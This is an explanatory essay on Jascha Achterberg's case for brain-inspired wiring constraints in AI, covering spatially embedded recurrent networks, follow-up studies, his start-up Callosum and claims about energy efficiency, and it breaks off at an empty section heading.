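# Jascha Achterberg's case for brain-inspired constraints in AI

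## What does Achterberg argue, and on what grounds?

Jascha Achterberg is a neuroscientist and AI researcher at the University of Oxford. He works in NeuroAI, which uses neuroscience to build or study AI, and AI to study brains. A NeuroAI researcher might borrow a wiring pattern from the cortex for a new network, or train a network on a task that monkeys perform and compare its activity with recordings from the monkeys' neurons. Achterberg's central idea is that brains are organized the way they are largely because they have to work with little energy in a small space, and that AI designers can learn from how brains work within those limits.

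Achterberg took his doctorate at Cambridge under John Duncan and Matthew Botvinick, in collaboration with Google DeepMind and Intel, and now holds a research fellowship at St John's College, Oxford. In his college profile, *Dr Jascha Achterberg*, he says he works out how the brain divides labour among its regions, then reproduces those principles in algorithms and circuits to see which feature brings which benefit. His published case concerns efficiency, flexible thinking and scientific understanding. The argument that brain-like design would make AI safer comes from other researchers.

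Achterberg also has a commercial interest in the idea. He is chief technology officer of Callosum, which he founded in 2024 with his frequent co-author Danyal Akarca, according to the start-up backer Entrepreneur First. The company sells software that splits an AI job into parts and sends each to the model and chip best suited to it. It raised $10.25 million in February 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads*. Dina (2026) reported in *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* that it raised another $100 million in August, some of it from the British state. The founders present the product as an application of their brain research, so Achterberg gains if customers accept that research as a guide to computing. His best-known papers date from 2023, before the company existed, but his 2026 work on data centres, written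 with company colleagues, directly supports the product.

### From energy to architecture

The argument starts from the resources that connections in the brain use. Growing a link between two neurons takes material, and maintaining it and sending signals along it take energy. This wiring cost rises with a connection's strength and length, so a nerve fibre that crosses the whole brain needs far more material and energy than one that reaches a neighbouring cell. Akarca, in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, traces the idea to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who proposed more than a century ago that nervous systems economise on material, space and time.

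Doubling the number of brain regions roughly quadruples the wiring needed to connect them all directly to one another. Connecting 100 regions would take 4,950 links, and connecting 200 would take 19,900. In *Building Artificial Neural Circuits for Domain-General Cognition*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) conclude that a brain as large as ours cannot let every region communicate equally with every other.

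Evolution arrived at a compromise. Brains are highly modular, meaning they divide into groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections between them. A few well-connected hubs join the groups. The result is a small-world network, which has tightly knit neighbourhoods and short paths between any two points. Air travel works similarly. Almost no pair of small towns has a direct flight, but a passenger can get from one small town to another on a different continent in three or four flights.

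Achterberg finally extends the argument from brains to machines, claiming that systems facing similar problems under similar limits should come to resemble one another. This is the least secure part of the argument. Studies of real brains have found that connections use energy and that brains have modules, but resemblance follows only if there are few good solutions. Many species share the same broad brain layout, but they could have inherited it from common ancestors rather than each arriving at it under pressure.

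An artificial network is a cleaner test because it has no ancestors. It normally has no wiring cost either, because its units are entries in a table, with no distances between them. Researchers can add one by giving each unit a position in an imaginary box, which is called spatial embedding, and then penalizing long connections. In 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and their colleagues did this with a recurrent neural network, whose units feed their activity back into the network so that it can hold information over time, such as a goal that is no longer visible. Their experiment with this spatially embedded recurrent neural network, or seRNN, is the main one behind the argument.

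### The 2023 primer

Wiring economy helps to explain why a brain has specialised regions, but not how the same brain can both plan a holiday and mend a bicycle. Achterberg and colleagues took up that question in a 2023 primer for a symposium on generalist AI. In this review, which includes no new experiment, they consider which features of the brain's overall layout might help one model handle many kinds of task without extra training for each.

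Their answer centres on the Multiple Demand system, a set of brain regions, many in the frontal cortex, that becomes highly active whenever a person works on any kind of complex problem. In their account, regions that specialise in language, memory or the senses send information to this system, which compresses it into an abstract description of the problem, works on that description, and sends control signals back. For instance, knowing that the keys are probably on the kitchen table changes what a person notices there.

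A core of this kind depends on long connections across the brain, which the wiring cost discourages. So the argument needs two forces. Wiring cost pushes computation into local modules, while hard tasks make some long-distance links worth having anyway. With wiring cost alone, nothing would push a network to develop a Multiple Demand system.

The primer recommends three features of the Multiple Demand system to designers of AI. The first is global recurrence, meaning long loops that carry a result out to distant regions and back. Specialised regions pass signals mostly forwards, with only short local loops. Engineers had tried loops in artificial networks for decades and found them hard to train on long sequences, because the learning signal fades as it travels back through many steps. The transformer, the design behind large language models, avoids this problem with a mechanism called attention,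 which processes a whole sequence at once and learns which parts are relevant to which. Achterberg and colleagues accepted that attention could probably replace short, local loops, but they expected researchers to need global ones eventually. They pointed to models that gave impressive answers yet had a poor grasp of everyday physics.

The next measure is communicability, which is how easily signals pass between two units along all the direct and indirect routes that join them. Two railway stations with no direct train but a dozen easy connections have high communicability. In the brain, communicability varies a great deal. Specialised regions exchange signals mainly with their neighbours, while the Multiple Demand system reaches almost everywhere. The idea had little use in AI for a long time because convolutional networks, for years the standard design for images, pass information fairly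 evenly from layer to layer.

That changed once engineers began to join trained models, such as one for images and one for text. Linking every part of one to every part of the other would be wasteful, so engineers have to choose where the links go. The primer cites a model that joined two such networks through special bridge layers, merged their information gradually, and beat earlier models on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the placement of links matters, but much weaker evidence that engineers should copy the brain's placement.

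The remaining recommendation, which has the least support of anything in the primer, is to let connections change over short periods. Connections in the Multiple Demand system change constantly, so the same neurons can take on new roles as a problem unfolds. A language model usually keeps its connection strengths fixed after training, yet it can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Achterberg and colleagues concede that changing activity can support this sort of learning without any change in the connections, and they think much of what brains do works that way too. They suggest only that rapid rewiring might become necessary when a system has to direct the flow of information across a whole network.

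Achterberg and colleagues want engineers to "soft-code" useful patterns from the brain rather than copy its anatomy. Hard-coding the anatomy would mean building a language region and a frontal core and fixing the connections between them. Soft-coding turns the patterns into inductive biases, which are built-in preferences that steer learning towards some solutions without dictating them. For example, most people drawing a curve through scattered points prefer a smooth line, but will draw a sharp bend if the points clearly show one.

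One way to create such a preference is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective to favour some networks over others. If every connection adds a small penalty, training tends to keep only the connections that improve performance by more than that penalty.

The primer's reason for this choice is practical. The space of possible designs is vast, and a preference can guide the search while learning settles the details. Anatomy also mixes useful structure with leftovers of evolution and features that serve the needs of a body, and a preference lets training drop what a task does not require. The choice also has a scientific benefit. When modules appear in a network whose designer only penalized connections, the penalty is a candidate explanation for them, which it could not be if the designer had built the modules in by hand.

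### Robots and computing clusters

When the seRNN study appeared in November 2023, Achterberg gave his practical conclusions in *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023), a press release from Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that had supported his doctorate. He said that the brain's ability to solve complex problems, together with its very low energy use, helps to explain its structure. He expected the same pressures to act on robots in the physical world, which have to process a constant stream of information from their sensors while moving their bodies towards a goal. Many will have to do so on a limited supply of electricity. Such a system, he said, "will probably need a brain structure similar to ours".

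He contrasted this with systems that run on large computing clusters, which in his view specialise in very different tasks from the ones people do. He thought an AI that solves human-like problems would end up looking much more like a brain than those systems do.

The claim therefore covers only machines that do roughly what animals do, on hardware with roughly an animal's resource limits. A capable robot that ran for hours on a small battery would count against it if the robot's network showed no trace of modules or hubs. A chess program with the same kind of network, running in a data centre, would not, because it neither faces an animal's problems nor has to run on an animal's energy supply.

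It is less clear how much each condition matters on its own. Eight months earlier, the primer had recommended brain-like features for large multimodal models, which run on clusters. The two positions are consistent if the task matters most, because a model meant to be as versatile as a person would then need these features wherever it runs. But limited power, which is central to the argument about robots, would then be secondary.

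Achterberg also saw a scientific use for the constraints. Researchers can adjust them in an artificial network and see whether it begins to resemble the brains of particular individuals, an experiment nobody can run on a living brain.

### The turn to data centres

By 2026 Achterberg's position had changed. In 2023 he had set large computing systems apart from brains, but he now argued for redesigning them on principles he also found in brains. He also drew on a different feature of the brain, moving from the length of connections and the resources they require to diversity among the parts. Kahn reports the founders' reasoning that a brain becomes intelligent by combining many specialised cells and circuits, not by copying one type of neuron billions of times, and that AI computing should do the same.

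Achterberg still made his case conditional on the task. "Simple problems, single models are perfectly fine," he told Kahn, and he limited the case for mixing models and chips to work with many different steps, such as automating payments or computer use. Office workers do these jobs, and Callosum runs them in data centres, so his 2023 distinction between human tasks and cluster tasks no longer holds even for his own product. Akarca went further in the same interview and said that their work proves the big laboratories wrong to bet on a single model.

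Achterberg had added an argument from resilience by August. In *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer*, an announcement published by Callosum investor AlbionVC, he says that AI spread over many kinds of chip depends less on any one company or country. That may well be true, but the argument is about supply chains and doesn't depend on brains being made of varied parts.

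Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), who all work at Callosum, set out the theory behind the new position in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*. They argue that any system whose members jointly produce something will become more varied as it improves, up to a limit set by the variety of the work. They mean this to cover ecosystems and economies as well as brains and computers.

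Their model places all possible operations on a circle. Each agent, which might represent a worker or a chip, has a bell-shaped range of skills around one speciality, and a network determines which agents collaborate. The demand on the system is another curve on the same circle, and an optimiser adjusts the agents until their joint output covers it as well as possible. Performance is 1/(1 + *L*), so a perfect system scores 1. The loss *L* combines the part of the mismatch that comes from the task with a penalty for straying from what the hardware does well.

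In one simulation, Artis and colleagues gave six agents a varied workload. When all six were pushed strongly towards the same speciality, as in a data centre full of identical chips, they scored about 0.69. Agents that could specialise freely scored 0.99. When the researchers fixed the hardware in the mix that the free agents had found, the score was 0.94. Shifting each speciality away from that mix by only about 3% of the way round the circle lowered the score to 0.81, which removed half of the advantage over identical chips. So even in the model, mixed hardware gives a large advantage only if the operator can predict the workload well.

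Another simulation varied the number of agents from 2 to 25, with a demand that had two peaks. The mixed system came close to its best performance with four agents, and the uniform one needed about eleven to match it. Artis and colleagues warn that these numbers do not correspond to real machines. They also grant that the two approaches perform equally well with unlimited resources, so their case for variety depends on resources being limited. The set-up favours their argument, though. It centres the uniform hardware midway between the two peaks, where there is little work to do, while real graphics chips excel at matrix multiplication, the operation that large models use most. The model also treats a workload as a simple spread of operations, although in practice many steps have to wait for others. Artis and colleagues list this as a limitation and make a first attempt to address it in an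 appendix.

They count an announcement by Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, as support. They first shared the manuscript on 26 February 2026, and on 16 March Nvidia announced a system that combines several kinds of accelerator. Nvidia must have begun that design long before it could have read the paper, so the announcement is some evidence that other engineers had independently seen value in mixed hardware. It does not show whether the gains come from the mechanism in the model.

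## What happens when a neural network has to pay for its wiring?

Achterberg, Akarca and their colleagues gave their network a task adapted from animal research. Gates Cambridge describes the task as a simplified version of the mazes that neuroscientists use with rats and macaques, in which the animal combines several pieces of information to find the shortest route.

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) reused the task in a follow-up, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, with Achterberg and Akarca as senior authors. A goal appears in one corner of a three-by-three grid for 20 time steps, then disappears for 10. Two possible moves then appear for 20 steps, and the network has to choose the one that ends closer to the goal. The moves alone don't determine the answer, so the network has to hold the goal in its activity during the gap.

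### The penalty

The network has 100 units at evenly spaced points in an imaginary box measuring 5 by 5 by 4. Training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them to minimise a sum:

total loss = task error + γ × Σ|*W* ⊙ *D* ⊙ *C*|

*W* is the table of connection weights, *D* holds the distances between units, and *C* holds their communicability. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so each connection adds to the penalty its weight times its length times the communicability of the two units it joins. The number γ sets how much wiring matters relative to mistakes. For comparison, researchers train networks with the plain penalty γ × Σ|*W*|, called L1 regularisation, which depends on a connection's strength but not its length.

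Communicability comes from the weights themselves:

*C* = exp(*S*^(−1/2) *W* *S*^(−1/2))

Here *S* is a diagonal matrix of each unit's strength, meaning the total weight of its connections. The calculation ignores whether weights are positive or negative. Dividing by strength keeps a few very strong connections from dominating the result. The matrix exponential adds up routes of every length, counting direct links in full, two-step routes at a half, three-step routes at a sixth, and so on.

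In a small example, three units stand in a line, one step apart, and all three possible links have a weight of 0.5. Every unit has a strength of 1, and every pair has a communicability of about 0.704. If we count each link once and leave out γ, each short link adds 0.5 × 1 × 0.704, or 0.352, to the penalty. The long link adds twice that, for a total of about 1.41.

Cutting the long link leaves two short ones. The communicability of each remaining pair rises to about 0.831, because each end unit now has only one link to carry all its traffic. The total still falls to about 0.83. Cutting a short link instead leaves one short and one long link, for a total of about 1.25.

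| Links in the network | Full penalty | Plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Long link cut | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| One short link cut | 1.25 | 1.0 |

Cutting the long link reduces the full penalty more than three times as much as cutting a short one, so training will tend to remove the long link unless the task needs it. The plain penalty does not favor either cut.

### What the networks turned into

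The trained seRNNs developed hubs. In *Spatially-embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, the abstract of a talk on the study, Achterberg adds that they became modular small-world networks and that units with similar functions ended up near one another.

The researchers found the behaviour of single units more surprising. Units responded to a mixture of things, rather than just to a goal at the top left or a move to the right, and the mixture changed during a trial. The same unit could help to encode several locations in the maze. This is mixed selectivity, which neuroscientists also find in the brains of complex animals. Achterberg calls the code energetically efficient, presumably because a network needs fewer units if each has several uses. Mixed selectivity also makes any one unit harder to interpret.

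Achterberg's larger claim is that these features are related. Neuroscientists have often studied the brain's wiring separately from how its neurons encode information, but here both kinds of feature appeared under one penalty. Duncan Astle, a co-author, told Gates Cambridge that the result "tells us something fundamental" about why brains are organised as they are.

The findings about wiring have held up fairly well in other settings. Sheeran and colleagues trained spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, to recognise spoken digits in English and German. The networks they analysed scored above 45%, compared with 5% for guessing. The seRNNs were again more modular than networks with the plain penalty, so the effect doesn't depend on the maze-like task or on one type of unit.

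Aslan and Nitschke (2025), at the University of Cape Town, applied the same penalty to a foraging task in *Paying the Price for Reach*. The network sees a season, waits 10 steps, then sees a coloured food and must decide whether to eat it. For instance, yellow food is safe all year, but red food is safe only in autumn. They trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 units, 20 times at each penalty strength. Average accuracy never fell below 88%. Connections became shorter as the penalty rose, though a few long ones usually remained even at the heaviest penalty.

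Raising the wiring penalty had a less consistent effect on modularity, which didn't increase steadily in every network. In the two larger networks, it rose with the penalty to between 0.15 and 0.18, which is modest on a scale where 0 means no more links within groups than expected by chance. The 50-unit networks already scored about 0.26 under weak penalties, and their modularity fell before it rose again.

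The follow-ups mostly measured wiring, accuracy and overall activity, so the evidence for mixed selectivity still rests largely on the original study.

### Which part of the penalty matters?

Networks with the plain penalty also became more modular as they learned, but their weights were distributed differently from those in the seRNNs. Sheeran and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is high when weight is spread evenly over many connections and low when a few connections hold most of it. Entropy was low in modular seRNNs but high in modular networks with the plain penalty. A network can be modular in many ways, and the seRNNs' wiring penalty confines training to a small subset of them.

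Some of this follows directly from the penalty, since penalizing long connections will concentrate weight on short ones. To see what each term added, Sheeran and colleagues also trained some networks with only the distance term and others with only the communicability term. They trained 1,000 ordinary networks and 100 spiking ones in each group, with gradually rising penalties. The distance-only networks had the lowest entropy of all, so the distance term is enough to concentrate the weights without communicability.

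The penalty applies only to connections, but it also affects the network's activity. Distance is the same in both directions, so the seRNNs' weights became more symmetrical, with the connection from one unit to another about as strong as the connection back. This changed the network's eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how its patterns of activity grow, fade or oscillate. The eigenvalues lost the part that describes oscillation and spread over a wider range. Sheeran and colleagues suggest that a similar effect in brains could help neurons work on many timescales.

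The distance term implicitly requires the units to stay put. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, point out that if the units could move, they would probably all drift to the centre of the box. The seRNN only penalises distance, so nothing would hold them apart. Real neurons take up room, which prevents this. Distance can also be useful because it delays signals, and barn owls locate sounds with the help of precisely tuned delays between neurons.

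Mészáros and colleagues built that benefit into spiking networks of 128 units by making signals take longer to travel farther. They also let training move the units. Even with no wiring penalty, these networks relied mainly on short connections, and removing their longest connections did less harm than in networks that learned each delay separately. Adding a distance penalty made them more modular and more efficiently wired. But the plain penalty produced more clustering than the distance penalty did, and clustering is one of the two properties that define a small-world network.

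### Real brains in place of the box

In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) replaced the evenly spaced points, a crude approximation of a cortex, with data from the visual cortex of a mouse. An earlier project had recorded the activity of neurons there and then mapped the same neurons with an electron microscope. The researchers trained eleven versions of a 312-unit network, 20 times each, on three tasks. The first was the maze-like task. In the second, the network judged which of two options dominated a noisy signal, and in the third it had to respond or hold back. Some versions also began training with weights based on how closely pairs of real neurons had fired together.

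| Design | Maze-like task | Noisy signal | Respond or hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| seRNN on a grid | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| seRNN with real positions | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Real positions and cortical starting weights | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the mouse's communicability | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |

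Guessing gives 50% on the last two tasks, so the 2023 design on its grid did no better than the plain penalty. Real positions helped on two tasks, and the starting weights helped most overall. Shuffling those weights among the units made no significant difference, so a unit doesn't have to copy a particular neuron.

The low scores for the simpler designs warrant some caution, because Sheeran and colleagues had networks of both kinds that passed 90% on the maze-like task. Shakiba and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every design, which may have been too high for the simpler ones, although they report that moderate changes did not alter the overall pattern.

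Their results also show that brain-like structure doesn't always come with good performance. The grid seRNN had a clear small-world structure but performed at chance on two of the three tasks. The most accurate design had weak modules and was barely more small-world than a random network. In 2023 Achterberg said his network had its structure because it helped with brain-like problems. That may be true of his network, but these results count against it as a general rule.

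Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*. They asked whether spatial networks could predict activity in human brains. Each network had 100 units, and each unit stood for a region of the left hemisphere. The network had to remember a stimulus and respond only when an exact match appeared among three later ones. One group of networks had no constraints. In a second group, information entered only through visual regions and left only through association regions, which in the brain combine information from several senses. A third group had the same restrictions, plus a penalty that encouraged stronger links between regions that are close together in real brains.

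Beyh and colleagues then extracted the five main patterns of activity from each trained network and measured how much of 100 people's brain activity those patterns captured. The people had been scanned with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, while doing a different memory task. The spatial networks' patterns beat random sets of five patterns by an average of 5.5 standard deviations. Those from the other two groups of networks did no better than chance.

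Neighbouring brain regions tend to be active together, so any network with smooth spatial patterns might do well on this test. To check, Beyh and colleagues rotated the brain map to create 200 false layouts that kept the smoothness but put regions in the wrong places, and retrained the networks on each. These networks scored 3.4 on average, and none scored as well as those with the real layout. Smoothness explains a good part of the result, but the real anatomy also contributes.

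The unconstrained networks were still the best at the task, with 92% accuracy against 76% for the spatial ones. Most of that gap came from the restricted entrances and exits, since networks with only that restriction scored 74%. With that restriction in place, the distance penalty helped. The spatial networks needed about 11,700 rounds of training to level off, and the others about 21,200.

The order of events during training is perhaps the most interesting result. At first, the weights closely matched the brain's distances, but the networks still failed the task and predicted brain activity no better than chance. Later this match weakened, and the networks developed hubs and longer connections as their accuracy rose. This is what one would expect from the two opposing forces in the 2023 primer.

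### From resemblance to cause

The experiments show that a wiring penalty and a task are together enough to produce some features of real brains in a small network. They don't show that the need to limit wiring gave real brains their structure, because other causes might have produced the same features.

Other causes can produce similar features. The plain penalty, which ignores distance, also produces modules and clustering. In the simulations in *Short excitatory projections promote burst activity and modular functional organization*, adding short links between excitatory neurons made activity more modular, while the overall wiring stayed close to random.

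A precise match to the brain would be better evidence than a general likeness, but the 2023 penalty does not produce one. Tracing studies of macaque and mouse brains by Gămănuț, Van Essen and colleagues, in *Spatial embedding and wiring cost constrain the functional layout*, support a rule that connections fall off exponentially with distance. In *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data*, Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in networks laid out like macaque and human cortex, and found it only when the penalty rose with the square of a connection's weight. The 2023 study penalized the weight itself, which tends to remove weak connections entirely, whereas a squared penalty mostly leaves them in place.

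Both penalties discourage wiring, so the basic idea still holds. But many penalties are possible, and researchers who choose among them by how brain-like the results look will eventually find one that gives a good match. The results would be more convincing if researchers fixed the penalty in advance, using measurements of the resources that connections use in living tissue.

Studies of real nervous systems offer some independent support. According to *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, wiring cost explains much of the modular structure of macaque cortex. In the worm *C. elegans*, many of whose neurons are clustered in its head, a model based on wiring cost alone did not reproduce the strong modules of the real network. The model also needed a preference for short routes between neurons. This fits Achterberg's view that brains balance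 cost against performance.

Another weakness is that choosing one move in a tiny maze is much simpler than the flexible thinking that the primer was meant to explain. The original design also gives every unit direct access to the input and reads the answer from all of them, so information never has to cross the box, which removes much of the need for long connections. Beyh and colleagues avoided this problem by separating the inputs from the outputs. So did Sevenster and colleagues, who trained single networks on 12 to 26 tasks, with many of those networks scoring above 95%. These were still standard laboratory tasks, but a network that has to move information across a whole cortex is a much fairer test of the theory.

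A more technical objection is that communicability makes sense only if signals spread the way its formula assumes. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, explain that the formula describes a cascade in continuous time. They used the resolvent instead, which describes a cascade that leaks a little at every step. The choice makes a large difference for long routes. Before link strengths are included, communicability gives a five-step route a weight of 1/120, while the resolvent as they set it gives about 1/3. In a network like the seRNN, signals move one connection per time step and a trial lasts 50 steps, so signals have plenty of time to travel routes to which communicability gives almost no weight.

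Sharma and colleagues also found that wiring can be a poor guide to function. They trained small networks to average four groups of inputs separately, which seems to require four modules. The connections among the internal units showed little sign of these modules and had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ideal solution, while the map of multi-step routes from input to output had a correlation of 0.99. A network can evidently keep its computations separate without visible modules, so finding modules in a brain or an seRNN isn't enough to show how it computes.

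However, most of the 2023 findings don't depend on communicability. Sheeran and colleagues' networks concentrated their weights with distance alone, and Beyh and colleagues' networks developed hubs under a penalty with no communicability term. Small-world structure seems to depend on it more, since in Shakiba and colleagues' comparison it was strong in the designs that penalised communicability directly and close to random in the others.

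Achterberg had hoped to adjust the constraints until a network resembled a particular person's brain. *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks* (Rovný, Akarca and colleagues, including Achterberg, 2024) took a step towards this by training a 246-unit network to match the communicability of one person's brain scan. The network solved the maze-like task perfectly and its wiring came to resemble the scan, but the scan had been part of the training objective. Beyh and colleagues found, more convincingly, that the more closely a network's weights matched the distances in a particular person's brain, the better it predicted that person's brain activity, which it had never seen in training. The correlation was only 0.25, but evidence of this kind could eventually tie the constraint to real brains.

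## Do these constraints make capable AI cheaper to run?

A network can economise by having shorter connections in the imaginary space where its units are placed, by keeping more units inactive, or by using less electricity on a real chip. In a brain, short nerve fibres and inactive neurons both save energy, but an artificial network can have short connections and inactive units and still use as much electricity as before.

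Akarca told the University of Cambridge in 2023 that "the overall wiring cost of the system we've created is much lower" than in a typical AI system, but he gave no figure. The remark is probably true, mostly because the system was trained to reduce its wiring cost. The units of a typical AI system have no positions, so the sensible comparison is with a network whose units occupy the same space but which trained without a penalty on wiring. Even a much lower wiring cost than that network's would not show whether the system uses less power.

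### Why shorter wiring may save no electricity

A graphics processor stores a network's weights as a table of numbers and multiplies whole blocks of the table at once. The 100-unit seRNN's table has 10,000 entries, and even if training reduced 90% of them to zero, an ordinary multiplication would still go through all 10,000 at every time step. Shorter connections don't reduce the computation either, because the units' positions appear only in the training penalty and could be deleted after training without changing the network's outputs.

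Inactive units save little energy on graphics processors, which normally do the same multiplication whether a unit's activity is 0 or 1. Neurons, by contrast, spend most of their energy on firing, and a cortical neuron fires only about once every ten seconds, according to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that sparse computation and event-based signals would bring minimal benefit on current AI hardware.

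Moving data between memory and processor takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it, as Zador, Fellous and colleagues explain in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a 2026 paper from a US National Science Foundation workshop. A model with fewer or less precise numbers can therefore save electricity, because the chip has less data to move. Shortening a model's imaginary connections without reducing its size doesn't save electricity, because the chip still has to move the same amount of data.

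Other hardware could turn more of these savings into lower electricity use. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, compute only when a spike arrives, so inactive units save power. Compute-in-memory chips do the arithmetic where the weights are stored, which avoids much of the data movement. In University of Michigan Engineering's *A hardware-software co-design to efficiently run AI on edge devices* (2026), the engineer Wei Lu calls compute-in-memory chips rigid and a poor match for transformers, but ideal for state-space models, which keep a running summary of their input.

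Shorter wiring should matter most on a chip where each unit has a fixed place and signals travel along physical wires. A designer could then use the real distances between units in the penalty. The seRNN studies so far have used simulated networks.

Some published energy figures are estimates made on paper. The University of Surrey's *Brain-inspired AI could cut energy use and boost performance* describes a method that gives a network sparse, brain-like wiring. PsyPost's *The secret to sustainable AI may have been in our brains* reports that the network used less than 1% of the energy of a dense model, but the researchers calculated that figure from the amount of computation required, and they rewired only the input layer. Random wiring with a similar number of connections was less accurate. The brain-like pattern therefore helped accuracy, but most of the estimated energy saving presumably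 came from having few connections, whatever their pattern.

### Achterberg's later designs

Achterberg's later studies use constraints closer to those on a computer. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), Cook, Akarca and colleagues, with Achterberg as joint senior author, replaced the penalty on long connections with one on using large subnetworks. Their model is a mixture of experts, which routes each input to some of its subnetworks, called experts. Each of its three layers contains a recurrent expert with 16 units, another with 32, and a skip connection that does no computation. A router sets how much each contributes at every time step. The model learned 82 short tasks, such as reporting the stronger of several signals or remembering one over a delay.

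The routing penalty multiplies each expert's share of the output by the square of its size, because the number of stored weights grows with the square. The skip connection adds no penalty. Suppose the router gives 31% to the skip connection, 43% to the small expert and 26% to the large one. The penalty is 0.43 × 16² + 0.26 × 32², or about 376, compared with 1,024 for using only the large expert. Training then divides the penalty by the model's current error on the task, so the penalty for using large experts is small while the error is high and grows as the error falls.

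Cook and colleagues set three tests before they would call a route through the layers a pathway:

- **Consistency.** Separately trained models should develop similar routes for the same tasks. Across 20 runs, the average correlation between models was 0.03 without the routing cost and 0.15 with it. It reached 0.71 once the cost depended on performance.
- **Self-sufficiency.** A pathway should work without the experts outside it. When the researchers blocked experts that supplied less than 2.5% of a layer's output, the basic model's accuracy fell from 98% to about 16%. They then trained models while randomly switching off little-used experts. Blocking those experts now lowered accuracy from about 86% to the mid or high 70s.
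- **Distinctness.** The model should have several different pathways and reuse them for similar tasks. In the final model, a few large groups of more than 20 tasks shared similar routes, and many small groups had routes of their own.

Hard tasks moved towards the larger experts early in training, then gradually shifted to simpler ones as the model improved. Easy tasks went to simple experts almost immediately. Similarly, animals need the cortex to learn some complex skills but can later perform them with simpler brain regions. However, a task's difficulty correlated only modestly (0.31) with its early move to larger experts.

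Cook and colleagues did not measure electricity use, and a lower routing cost does not show that the model uses less. The model computes every expert's output before combining them, so giving the large expert a small share saves no work unless somebody then blocks that expert. The routing cost also leaves out the routers, each of which has 64 units, twice as many as the largest expert. This omission would matter less in a big model, where experts are much larger than routers. The random switching-off also lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, which Cook and colleagues consider relatively minor. They acknowledge that they would need larger models and harder tasks to find out whether the method scales.

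Achterberg's work on delays produced a more concrete saving by reducing memory use. In *Exploiting heterogeneous delays for efficient computation in low-bit neural networks*, Sun, Achterberg and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks in which each neuron learns how long to delay its spikes. In speech, a delay can make signals from an early sound and a later one reach the next neuron together. Learned delays raised accuracy from 49% to 91% on a standard dataset of spoken digits. They added only about two percentage points on hand gestures, which a network can mostly recognise without timing.

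Each neuron needs one delay but has many weights, so the delays take up little memory. They also allowed the researchers to limit each weight to one of three values (negative, zero or positive). The final network scored 90% with 0.174 million bits of parameters, or about 22 kB. Its layers contain roughly 108,500 weights, which at the usual 32 bits each would take up about 430 kB, or 20 times as much. Moving less data should use less electricity on a suitable chip, but the team ran the experiments on a graphics processor and measured memory rather than power. Delays also require the chip to store each spike until it is due, and they make the answer arrive later.

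Partly for that reason, Sun, Su and colleagues, including Achterberg, replaced long delays with a small, slow memory in each layer in *Algorithm-hardware co-design of neuromorphic networks with dual memory pathways* (2025). The memory works alongside the layer's fast spikes, an arrangement loosely based on the cortex, and typically holds 5–10% as many values as the layer has neurons. Their chip design keeps the memory next to the circuits that use it. On the spoken digits, the design was more than five times as energy-efficient as a network with delays on Loihi 2.

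This is the closest Achterberg's research comes to a saving in real electricity, but the figure comes from a detailed circuit simulation, not a manufactured chip. The researchers took the Loihi 2 results from an earlier publication and adjusted them for differences in manufacturing and voltage, and Intel hadn't optimised Loihi 2 for delays. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers ran the same trained network on two simulated designs, and their own was 2.5 times as efficient. Both designs had the brain-inspired memory, so that gain came from better circuit engineering.

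Sun and colleagues intend the chip mainly for small devices that process sensor data locally. This use fits Achterberg's 2023 prediction about robots with limited power, and it is where brain-inspired efficiency has the best chance of being useful soon.

### How large is the gap between brains and AI?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. People often use that figure to compare brains with AI, but they count very different things on the AI side.

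Chiel and colleagues compare the brain's power use with that of the world's largest supercomputer, which is more than a million times higher. Both figures measure power, but many people share a supercomputer, and most of its work has little in common with what a brain does. Zador and colleagues compare the brain's 20 watts with the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours it takes to train a leading language model. This compares a rate of energy use with a total. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 16,000 brains growing up. The trained model can then serve many people at once, whereas every person has to learn from scratch. The estimate for the brain also leaves out the evolution that shaped it.

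When GPT-4 was current, The Transmitter estimated that running a live chatbot conversation takes at least 100 times the power of a whole brain. It notes that this understates the brain's advantage, because only a small part of the brain's energy goes into talking. But an array of graphics processors can hold many conversations at once, which reduces that advantage.

The most relevant comparison would be the total energy used for learning over a lifetime. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) estimate that the brain uses orders of magnitude less than AI, and they recommend borrowing the brain's principles without copying its biology.

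The brain's advantage is clearly enormous, but how much of it comes from economical wiring is unknown. Brains also fire sparsely, store memories where they compute, and tolerate noise, none of which a distance penalty reproduces. They tolerate noise so well that up to 90% of spikes can fail to release any neurotransmitter at a given connection.

### The objection from scale

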